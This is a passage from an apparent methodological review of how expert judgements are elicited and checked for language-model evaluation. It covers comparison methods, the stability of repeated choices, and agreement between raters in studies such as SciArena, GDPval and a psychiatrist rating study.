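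If experts never contradicted themselves, an ordinary sorting program could rank 47 models with about 220 comparisons. But experts are least reliable on close pairs, and an adaptive program keeps selecting those pairs, so it has to repeat many of them.

Adaptive selection also makes it harder to notice that the scores are wrong. After the first 200 comparisons in the earlier example, the program would predict that A beats C 78% of the time and might spend its remaining questions on closer pairs. It could then miss that A actually beats C only 50% of the time. Setting aside some questions for randomly chosen pairs reduces this risk but makes the process somewhat less efficient.

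*The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) describes a method that needs only m − 1 comparisons for m items. It runs a knockout tournament among the items. In each match, the expert picks the better item and puts blank cards between the two to show how much better it is. No cards means a gap of one unit, one card means two, and so on. Every match eliminates one item, so m − 1 matches leave a single winner.

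They illustrate the method with a colleague's four favourite films. She preferred *Back to the Future* to *The Matrix* by 2 units and *The Batman* to *Rocky* by 1. In the final, she preferred *Back to the Future* to *The Batman* by 4. The gaps between films she never compared can be calculated from these. *Back to the Future* leads *Rocky* by 4 + 1 = 5, and *The Matrix* leads *The Batman* by 4 − 2 = 2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 1 for *Back to the Future*, 0.6 for *The Matrix*, 0.2 for *The Batman* and 0 for *Rocky*.

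García-Zamora and colleagues present the result as consistent by design, but it is consistent only because the expert has no opportunity to contradict herself. Four films have three independent gaps, and she answered three questions, so any answers would fit perfectly. If she had put down no cards in the final instead of three, *The Matrix* would have dropped below *The Batman*, and there would have been no way to tell from the data which ranking was right. The web tool does let users correct the ranking afterwards. In the demonstration, the user swaps the films in second and third place, which were never compared directly. The method has been demonstrated only on this example, and García-Zamora and colleagues leave its use in real decisions for future work.

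Other researchers use extra comparisons to improve or check the result. *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2019) makes the original card method more accurate by letting the expert give more information than the minimum. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) starts from a full set of comparisons, which may conflict, and randomly samples many spanning trees from it. Each tree links all m items with m − 1 comparisons, so it gives a complete ranking. The method then counts how often each item ranks above each other item.

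The example with A, B and C shows that relying on a single tree is risky. Any two of the three results are enough for a ranking, but B's position depends on which two are used. B comes in the middle with A–B and B–C, last with A–B and A–C, and first with B–C and A–C. With more items there are too many trees to check, but 9,604 random ones are enough to estimate each frequency to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The computer does this extra work, though the expert still has to supply the full set of comparisons.

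### When one score is not enough

In SciArena, a model's strength relative to its rivals seems to vary by discipline, but a single score assumes it is the same for every kind of question. Claude Opus 4, with 1,403 comparisons in total, scored 1109 in healthcare and 1000 in natural science, and o4-mini has a similar gap of 92 points. Given the number of votes, gaps this large are probably not all luck. A hospital would do better to use the healthcare scores, though they are less certain than the overall scores because they rest on fewer votes. For models with only about 200 comparisons, the scores by discipline are too noisy to use.

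The Bradley–Terry model also requires transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, and the odds of A beating C must equal the product of the other two odds, as in the calculation that gave 78%. Few leaderboards have enough data to check this pair by pair. SciArena has about 19 votes per pair on average, so a pair with a true win rate of 78% could easily come out at 60%. Pooling the errors across all pairs gives a stronger test.

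Rankings and best-of-several questions need a further assumption, Luce's choice axiom, which holds that adding an option never changes the relative odds of choosing between the existing ones. Suppose physicians are evenly split between models A and B, and a developer adds a near copy of A. Under the axiom, each of the three should now get a third of the first choices. In practice, the physicians who chose B would probably still choose it, and the rest would split between A and its copy. Someone who counted first choices would then think B was twice as popular as A. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the copy never appears beside both A and B.

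Finally, pooling votes treats all the judges as one person. Ten physicians who are each perfectly consistent can still produce the 70%, 60% and 50% from the earlier example. If five rank the models A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, C, A, then seven of the ten prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer A to C. A failure of transitivity in pooled votes therefore doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent. Other mixtures of rankings can even produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The developer can only find out whether individuals are inconsistent by recording who cast each vote and fitting the scores separately for each expert or group, which requires many more votes per person.

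### Modelling rules of thumb

Individuals can also violate transitivity, even when they choose carefully. Suppose a physician always picks the answer that is better on more of three criteria. Answer A is best on accuracy, second on clarity and worst on brevity. B is second on accuracy, worst on clarity and best on brevity. C is worst on accuracy, best on clarity and second on brevity. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no set of scores can reproduce the physician's choices.

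Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn people's rules of thumb from their choices. In the data they used, people saw descriptions of two patients and decided which should get an available kidney. Their model has two steps. It first edits each fact about a patient, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". It then adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

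P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σ[h_k(x_k) − h_k(y_k)]),

where x_k is fact k about patient x and h_k is a curve learned for that fact. This is still the Bradley–Terry formula, with each patient's score built from curves in the same way as the additive models that physicians can edit. One fact may also change the curves for the others.

The first study had 15 participants and the second had 40. Patients in the first differed in dependents, life gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day and crimes committed. In the second, they differed in elderly dependents, life gained, years waiting, working hours and obesity. Participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days. After removing repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, the researchers had about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's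 answers and tested it on the rest. They also tested five simulated decision-makers with known rules.

| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network for scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The version of the Bradley–Terry model that Cousins and colleagues tested does badly in the second study and the simulations. It calculates each patient's score with a neural network, which may have had too little data. Their logistic regression uses the same formula, but its score changes linearly with each fact about the patient, and it does nearly as well on real people as the two-step model. The results are therefore better evidence about how to calculate the scores than about the Bradley–Terry formula.

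The two-step model gives a clearer description of how someone decides. For one participant in the first study, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. The expected gain in life mattered only when a patient had no dependents, and crimes hardly mattered. Logistic regression showed that dependents and drinking were important and crimes were not, but it did not show the other patterns. Its accuracy for this person was 76%, against 78% for the two-step model, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, here in models of the expert. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they still need user studies to test whether people find the learned rules understandable and trustworthy.

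The simulations are better evidence, because the true rules are known. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more life, a point to each patient with any dependents and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The learned curves showed the jumps at one dependent and at six years. The two-step model beat the alternatives for four of the five decision-makers. The exception chose the patient who was better on more facts, a rule that can produce circular preferences. The two-step model probably did not win there because it still gives each patient a total score, which cannot represent such preferences.

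Applying this to language models would require turning each answer into a short list of facts, which is much harder than doing so for an invented kidney patient. SciArena's extended fit is a simple version of the idea, with length and citations as the facts. But it assumes each has a linear effect, so the tenth citation counts as much as the first. For a researcher who only checks whether an answer cites anything, citations after the first would make no difference. This preference could be strong even though the average effect is only 0.039.

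## Whether an expert gives the same answer twice

Cousins and colleagues fitted models to people's kidney choices, and the best model predicted about 90% of the answers held back for testing. It may have missed some or all of the rest because people sometimes answer the same question differently. If a physician prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, a developer who surveys her only on Monday can't distinguish her from a colleague who would pick A every time.

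### Repeating the question

Researchers check whether an answer reflects a lasting preference by hiding a few repeated questions among many new ones. They change the order of the options so that people are less likely to recognise a question or favour the same side of the screen. When choosing how long to wait before repeating a question, they have to balance the risk that people may remember their answer after a few minutes against the risk that they may have good reasons to think differently after a year.

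Few studies of language data check whether annotators give the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that made clear the interval before a question was repeated had repeated it within the same session. Two compared several intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew.

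### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients had the same features as those in the surveys that Cousins and colleagues modelled. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. When a pair was repeated, the patients swapped sides and their features were listed in a different order.

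The participants were members of the public, recruited online, with nothing at stake in the decision. Boerstler and colleagues removed any session in which someone failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by a decade. They also removed people who answered fewer than 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

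Stability is the share of times a person who was shown the same pair repeatedly picked their own more frequent choice. On the easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, average stability was at least 99%. It was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three contested pairs in the second study, and 89.7% on the one clearly contested pair in the first. On these contested pairs, people departed from their usual choice 10–14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

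In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

The scores slightly overstate the consistency of people whose answers vary, because whichever patient someone picks more often counts as their favourite. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59% on average over 20 showings.

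On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9 to 10 seconds). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how difficult each pair was from people's answers, since nobody had asked them how hard the choices felt. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and treated a pair as difficult if the two patients got similar scores. Stability rose with the gap between the scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the contested pairs). The number of facts that differed mattered much less, since one easy pair differed on all five and was still 99% stable.

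In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger survey, analysing 404 members of the public who had each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often on close calls and when they took longer to decide. The researchers estimated closeness only from questions that were not repeated, so its link to changed answers can't be a by-product of using the same answers to measure both.

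### Do people change how they decide?

The repeated pairs cover only six questions, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. The table gives average agreement for random forests.

| Models compared | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
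| Different people, all sessions pooled | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person with one fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison, because a session's model learned from about 60 answers and a pooled model from as many as 600, and models trained on fewer answers differ more by chance. This may partly explain why people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising. The simulated people always followed their rule, yet their session models still disagreed on 11–12% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from having so few answers.

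Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated people never wavered, so the gap could also arise if real people kept one way of deciding and wavered on close calls. Repeating the simulation with a realistic rate of wavering would show how much of the gap remains.

### Researchers and other specialists

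SciArena reports how consistently researchers judge answers in their own field. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of four disciplines. The original voters judged the same pairs of answers again after at least two weeks, and a second expert with a similar background judged each pair independently.

| Discipline | Same voter again (kappa) | Second expert (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) |
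| Healthcare | 91% (0.89) | 87% (0.82) |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% (0.94) | 78% (0.70) |
| Engineering | 93% (0.91) | 82% (0.75) |
| Average | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) |

With 100 questions per discipline, differences of a few points between the rows could be chance. Self-consistency is high overall, but expertise may not be the only reason. Voters had asked questions about their own research, so some may have remembered the answers two weeks later. The site also paired models at random, and choosing between a strong model and a weak one is easy.

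Users who judged answers to their own past questions were much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so 59% is further above chance than it would be with only two options. With so few comparisons, the difference between 74% and 59% could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

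Researchers have also tested whether other specialists repeat their judgements on questions that have a correct answer. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had compared seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and examiners were less consistent on pairs they rated as difficult.

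The researchers knew which prints matched, so they could also check whether examiners repeated their mistakes. Examiners repeated only 30% of the decisions that wrongly ruled out a match, and none of the four that wrongly declared one. A second look by the same examiner would therefore have changed most of these wrong decisions.

Pathologists estimate what share of a tumour's cells carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on a course in which pathologists scored 15 samples twice, on different days. The two scores fell on the same side of a 1% cut-off 96% of the time, and on the same side of a 50% cut-off 91% of the time. These figures measure consistency over a very short interval, among pathologists who were being taught a common method.

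Clear rules can raise consistency further. The single specialist who annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents for *Correction as Annotation* (2026) made the same decision at least 99% of the time when near-identical phrases came up weeks or months later. The documents are formulaic, so this is close to the easiest possible case. A physician choosing between two reasonable replies to a patient has no such rules to follow, and none of these studies shows how consistent that physician would be.

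### The ceiling on agreement

If a judge picks their favoured option 86% of the time and each answer is independent of the last, they will give the same answer twice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Two equally consistent judges with identical preferences will therefore disagree on about a quarter of such items. If each option is the favourite on half the items, their Cohen's kappa is only 0.52.

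The average hides differences between people, which raise the chance that one person asked twice gives the same answer. Suppose one judge always picks the same option and another picks their favourite 72% of the time, for an average of 86%. Their repeated answers agree 100% and 60% of the time, which averages to 80%. The contested kidney pairs in the second study had about this much spread, and their means and standard deviations imply that the same person asked twice gave the same answer roughly 80% of the time. The spread doesn't affect agreement between different people. If a group favours the same option 86% of the time on average, two judges drawn from it at random agree 76% of the time, however much its members differ.

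The same arithmetic limits how accurately any program can predict an expert's choices. Even a program that always predicted the option a judge favoured would match a single answer only 86% of the time on these items. If the judge's answers were independent, asking three times and taking the majority would identify the favoured option about 95% of the time. For a judge who chooses the favoured option only 55% of the time, the same method would identify it just 57% of the time.

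Repeat votes also help explain disagreement between experts. If two experts have the same preferences and each agrees with themselves 94% of the time, they should also agree with each other 94% of the time. On SciArena, experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, so instability could explain about 6 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 12 suggest that experts have different preferences. Instability could explain 9 of 13 points in healthcare but only 4 of 22 in the humanities and social sciences, where asking each voter again would do little to reduce disagreement.

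Abercrombie and colleagues studied less consistent judges. They had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and label them again two weeks later. The workers agreed with themselves on 74% of items and with each other on 67%. Most of the disagreement between workers could therefore come from individuals changing their own answers.

The ceiling assumes that each judge's tendencies stay the same between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. This would not happen if each annotator's scores varied independently and at the same rate in both rounds. Either the two had come to read the scale in a similar way, or both scored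 more carefully the second time.

### Why answers change

The easy kidney pairs count against a simple form of inattention, in which people answer some questions at random. Those people would have changed their answers on easy pairs too, but this happened at most 1% of the time, so they can have answered at random on no more than about 2% of showings. Changed answers also took longer, which counts against haste, although a distracted person can be slow. Slips of the finger don't explain much either, because people in the second study were asked to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in under 2% of cases.

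It is harder to rule out that people were only half paying attention. In two of the three easy pairs in the second study, every fact that differed favoured the same patient, so someone who read only the top line would usually have given the standard answer. On a contested pair, that person's answer would change whenever the order of the facts changed. Researchers could test this by checking whether people chose the patient favoured by whichever fact was listed first.

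Near-indifference fits more of the evidence. People changed their answers mainly when the patients' scores were close, and fingerprint examiners changed theirs mainly on borderline prints. A reversal matters little to an expert who is nearly indifferent between two answers, but it may matter a great deal to the patient who doesn't get the kidney. Such reversals also cause trouble for adaptive programs, which are designed to select close comparisons.

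A person may instead change strategy. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many participants, including most of the stable ones, relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as one would expect if people construct preferences while answering. The choices look the same in both cases, but a developer would want to discard the later answers if participants were tired and the earlier ones if they were working out their preferences.

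When an expert's answers change, the changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared one expert reader's analyses, made months apart, of three Sumerian myths. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar sequence each time, shifted by one step, which looks more like a second interpretation than carelessness.

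The order of someone's answers should help distinguish a real change of opinion from wavering. The stability score ignores this order, but the ten-session data include it. Someone who picks patient A in the first five sessions and B in the last five has a stability of 50%, as does someone who switches back and forth throughout. The first person switched once, whereas five A's and five B's in random order would contain about five switches. Showing a pair twice in one session also helps, because wavering should produce as many changes within a session as between sessions, while a slow change of mind should appear mostly between sessions.

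Even if an expert changes their answer once and sticks with it, that doesn't show whether the new opinion is better considered than the old one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. A developer could show an expert their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Their reasons would distinguish an expert who thought the two options were about equal from one who noticed a drug interaction the second time.

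## Whether experts agree with one another

A hospital that asks one physician to choose a model needs to know whether another physician would have chosen the same one. Researchers test this by giving several experts the same outputs and comparing their answers. How much agreement they find depends on what they ask the experts to judge and how they calculate agreement.

### Professionals judging work in their own field

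*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and property brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's response, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

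For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, both unlabeled. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used long dashes. Seven models did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement as the average of

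1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

where H₁ and H₂ are the scores that two graders gave the same piece of work. A score is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Two graders who pick the same side therefore agree fully, two who pick opposite sides don't agree at all, and a grader who picks a side gets half credit for agreeing with one who calls a tie. They average this over all pairs of graders for each piece of work, then over all the work. The result is 70.8%.

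An average of 70.8% is less agreement than it may seem, because work that splits the three graders two to one still scores 33%. If two graders prefer the model's work and one prefers the human's, one of the three possible pairs agrees. If ties were rare, the average would mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of the work and split two to one on the rest.

The 0.708 figure also includes agreement by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, just as their own measure does. Under their definition, two graders who answered at random with the same habits would have an average agreement of at least 0.5, so the chance-corrected figure is at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42.

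Agreement was higher for weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to tell from a human's and less likely to win. But lopsided results raise raw agreement even if graders choose at random. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's did in 39%. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked at random with those odds would agree 78% of the time for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-5.

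Another check gives a rough idea of how often a second expert would overturn a verdict. Other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's, to assess how serious the failures were. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's work to be better. Some reviewers may have deferred to the original grader, because the wording of that option revealed that the grader had decided otherwise.

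Whether 71% is good enough depends on the decision. Each model's win rate comes from up to 1,980 comparisons, so one grader's odd verdict hardly affects the ranking. But a firm deciding whether to send a particular report to a client can rely much less on one expert's approval.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored each response alone. The research team wrote the prompts to cover conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. For example, they described the same drinking problem both indirectly, as an elaborate after-work routine, and directly, as drinking far too much. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

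The three psychiatrists had trained in the United States and had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. They discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes, then rated all 360 responses independently. Afterwards, each spent 45 to 60 minutes in an interview about how they had decided on their ratings.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
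|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
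| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All of these ICCs are poor by the usual convention. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

They report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. On average, the three scores differed from their mean by 0.60 of a point for responses about suicide and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The gap is small, equivalent to three raters agreeing on a response and one of them then moving by a point on two or three of the eight factors. Disagreement was also slightly higher for responses about hallucinations (0.602) than for those about suicide (0.598).

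Jafari and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in rater disagreement between suicide and ADHD (p = 0.022). However, ADHD had the lowest disagreement of the ten categories listed, and a comparison between categories at opposite ends of a list will often look significant by chance. Disagreement also depends on the quality of the responses, because if nearly all the ADHD responses deserved a 5, the raters would have had little room to disagree about them.

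### Whether their standards are incompatible

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that better measurement can't reconcile them. The interviews support this. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Rater C stressed that users come from different cultures and circumstances, and wanted the AI to state its limits explicitly.

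The raters also differed consistently in how they scored. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of cases and lower in only 15%. Strictness doesn't fully explain these differences, because a rater who was simply strict would have scored lower on everything. Raters B and C each scored higher than the other about equally often, but C scored much lower on empathy and boundaries and much higher on the two harm factors.

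Three raters are too few, though, to separate a clinical outlook from a personal habit. Another psychiatrist who emphasised culture might score like Rater A. The interviews also came after the ratings, so the raters may have been finding reasons for scores they had already given.

Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of Rater C's scores conflicts with the study's own scale. They take C's high scores for harm to mean that C saw the most harm, and combine this with C's low scores for empathy into a single critical outlook. But on the written scale, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm". If C followed the scale, C saw the least harm of the three raters, but found the responses cold and lacking disclaimers. That could still be a coherent view, but it is not the one they describe. If C read the scale backwards, the harm scores are mistakes.

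The figures for boundaries are also weaker evidence than they look. When Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases (163 of 170), which Jafari and colleagues present as a sign of fundamentally different standards. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so C would have given a 2 to about 157 of those 170 even if C's scores were unrelated to A's.

Jafari and colleagues also read the negative alpha as a sign that the others systematically scored low when one rater scored high. But alpha can be negative even when raters rank the responses identically. Suppose A gives three responses 4, 4 and 5, and C gives them 2, 2 and 3. Alpha is −0.36 because C's scores are always two points lower, while the single-rater ICC is 0.14. The psychiatrists' results on the boundaries factor also combine a negative alpha with a small positive ICC. If they had ranked the responses in opposite orders, the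 ICC would have been negative too. They seem to have ranked the responses slightly alike while using different parts of the scale.

The wording of the scale may have caused some of the disagreement. To earn a 4, a response must clearly state the AI's role and recommend professional care when needed. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Many responses may have fitted neither description because they suggested professional help and diagnosed nothing, but had no disclaimer. Rater A apparently gave credit for the referral, while Rater C marked responses down for the missing disclaimer. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral might have produced much more agreement.

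A and C would still disagree about whether an AI must say that it is an AI, but the scores don't show that the psychiatrists would rank the responses in conflicting orders.

### What a comparison would add

Direct comparisons would help settle this. A developer could show Raters A and C two responses to the same prompt and ask which handles the AI's limits better. If they only use the scale differently, they should usually choose the same response. If their standards conflict, they should agree about half the time or less. The developer could also show some pairs twice to measure how much of the disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure this because each psychiatrist rated each response once.

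The existing scores can't replace these comparisons, because Rater C gave both responses the same score for boundaries in at least 85% of all possible pairs.

Pairs that differ in a single sentence would be especially informative. The developer could take one response and add a reminder that it comes from an AI, not a professional. Rater C would presumably choose the version with the reminder. If Rater A did too, they would share a preference and differ only in how heavily they penalise a response without the reminder. If A chose the version without it, perhaps because the reminder sounds cold to someone in distress, their standards would conflict.

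### Agreement in other fields

Other researchers have measured expert agreement on quite different tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers that five language models gave to the same 200 medical exam questions. The physicians could see a reference answer and marked each answer correct or incorrect, but could abstain if they lacked the expertise. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They worked alone and did not practise together beforehand.

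In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) gave three experts 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions from four existing or new questionnaires, with little or no training.

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues, 2026), seven models explained 23 difficult cases for a new trainee. Five pathologists and three other clinicians scored each explanation from 1 to 5 based on how much revision it needed and whether it contained medical errors.

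| Study | Task | Raters | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Choosing between a model's work and a human's | 3 per piece of work | Agreement, half credit for ties | 70.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choosing the better answer about scientific papers | 2 researchers per pair | Kappa | 0.76 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Marking exam answers right or wrong | 10 physicians | Average kappa between pairs | 0.61 |
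| Philipp and colleagues | Rating how hard the questions are | 10 physicians | Alpha | 0.21 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Judging empathy in conversations | 3 experts | Weighted kappa | 0.11 to 0.84, median 0.58 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Scoring mental-health responses | 3 psychiatrists | ICC, one rater | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Kawai and colleagues | Scoring explanations of pathology reports | 5 pathologists | ICC, one rater, highest for any model | 0.14 |
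| Kawai and colleagues | The same explanations | 3 clinicians | ICC, one rater, highest for any model | 0.23 |
| Trehan and Chopra | Choosing a project's next research direction | 10 people | Match with the project's authors | 61% |

The values in the last column are on different scales. Even for the same physicians, two statistics can lead to opposite conclusions. In the exam study, pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from Google's small Gemma 3 4B model and on 83% of those from the larger 27B version. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). The small model got only about 14% of its answers right, so two physicians who marked most of its answers as wrong would often agree by chance.

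Measured agreement depends on the items being rated as well as on the statistic. The ICC falls when the items are all about equally good, however careful the raters are. Kawai and colleagues calculated a separate ICC for each model, so their figures measure how far pathologists agreed on which of the 23 cases that model had explained well, not on which model was best. The pathologists might have agreed more about the best model.

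The last row measures something different again, since it compares participants with the projects' authors and not with each other.

### What experts agree about

Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, and suggest that experts agree more when they have something definite to check. The ten physicians had an alpha of 0.60 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.21 on how hard the question was. The people and the questions were the same, but only correctness had a reference answer. The 0.60 may somewhat overstate agreement because it leaves out abstentions. The median physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest.

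Kumar and colleagues found a similar contrast in judgements of empathy. The median kappa between experts was 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences and 0.77 on how much practical advice it gave. For both judgements, an expert can point to a question or a suggestion in the text. The median was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to experts having to guess at intentions and feelings they can't see.

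The psychiatrists' ICCs were lowest for boundaries, likelihood of harm and severity of harm, which all involve a view about acceptable risk or the proper role of an AI. To judge how likely a response is to cause harm, a psychiatrist has to picture the person who will read it. As Rater B said in the interview, "I might imagine a different person than you do." But the average scores for harm were also high, so the responses may have been too similar in safety for the raters to agree on which were worse.

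A criterion's name is a poor guide to how much experts will agree on it. The psychiatrists' ICC for correctness was 0.20, lower than for active listening. Their definition of correctness covered clinical evidence, professional experience and common sense, and they had no reference answer. Two psychiatrists could therefore disagree about what was correct without either making a factual error. The physicians would probably have agreed less too if they had worked from memory.

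High agreement also doesn't prove that experts can see what they are judging. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study had a median kappa of 0.66 on how much effort the writer had put into a message, although the text can't show effort directly. They may all have relied on a visible sign such as length. But a short message can take longer to write than a long one, so experts who judge effort by length would agree with each other and still often be wrong.

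For some of the messages, Kumar and colleagues could compare the experts' scores with those of the people who had received the support. On six of the questions, the median kappa was 0.11 between experts and recipients and 0.33 between crowdworkers and recipients. The crowdworkers may have matched the recipients better only because both groups tended to give generous scores. Still, the experts agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the recipients.

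### How many experts to ask

If one expert's score is unreliable, a developer can average several. Over all eight factors, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. The averaging formula for the ICC, solved for the number of raters k, gives

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)),

where r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability the developer wants. For R = 0.80, a reasonable target for a consequential decision, k is 10.9, so the developer needs 11 psychiatrists. Active listening would need 10, severity of harm 18 and boundaries 42.

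Eleven raters is probably too few for a typical factor. The combined ICC of 0.269 is higher than the ICCs of six of the eight factors. This is probably because it counts raters as agreeing when they all score some factors higher than others, which doesn't show which responses are better. The eight factors' ICCs average 0.21, and at that level a developer would need about 16 raters.

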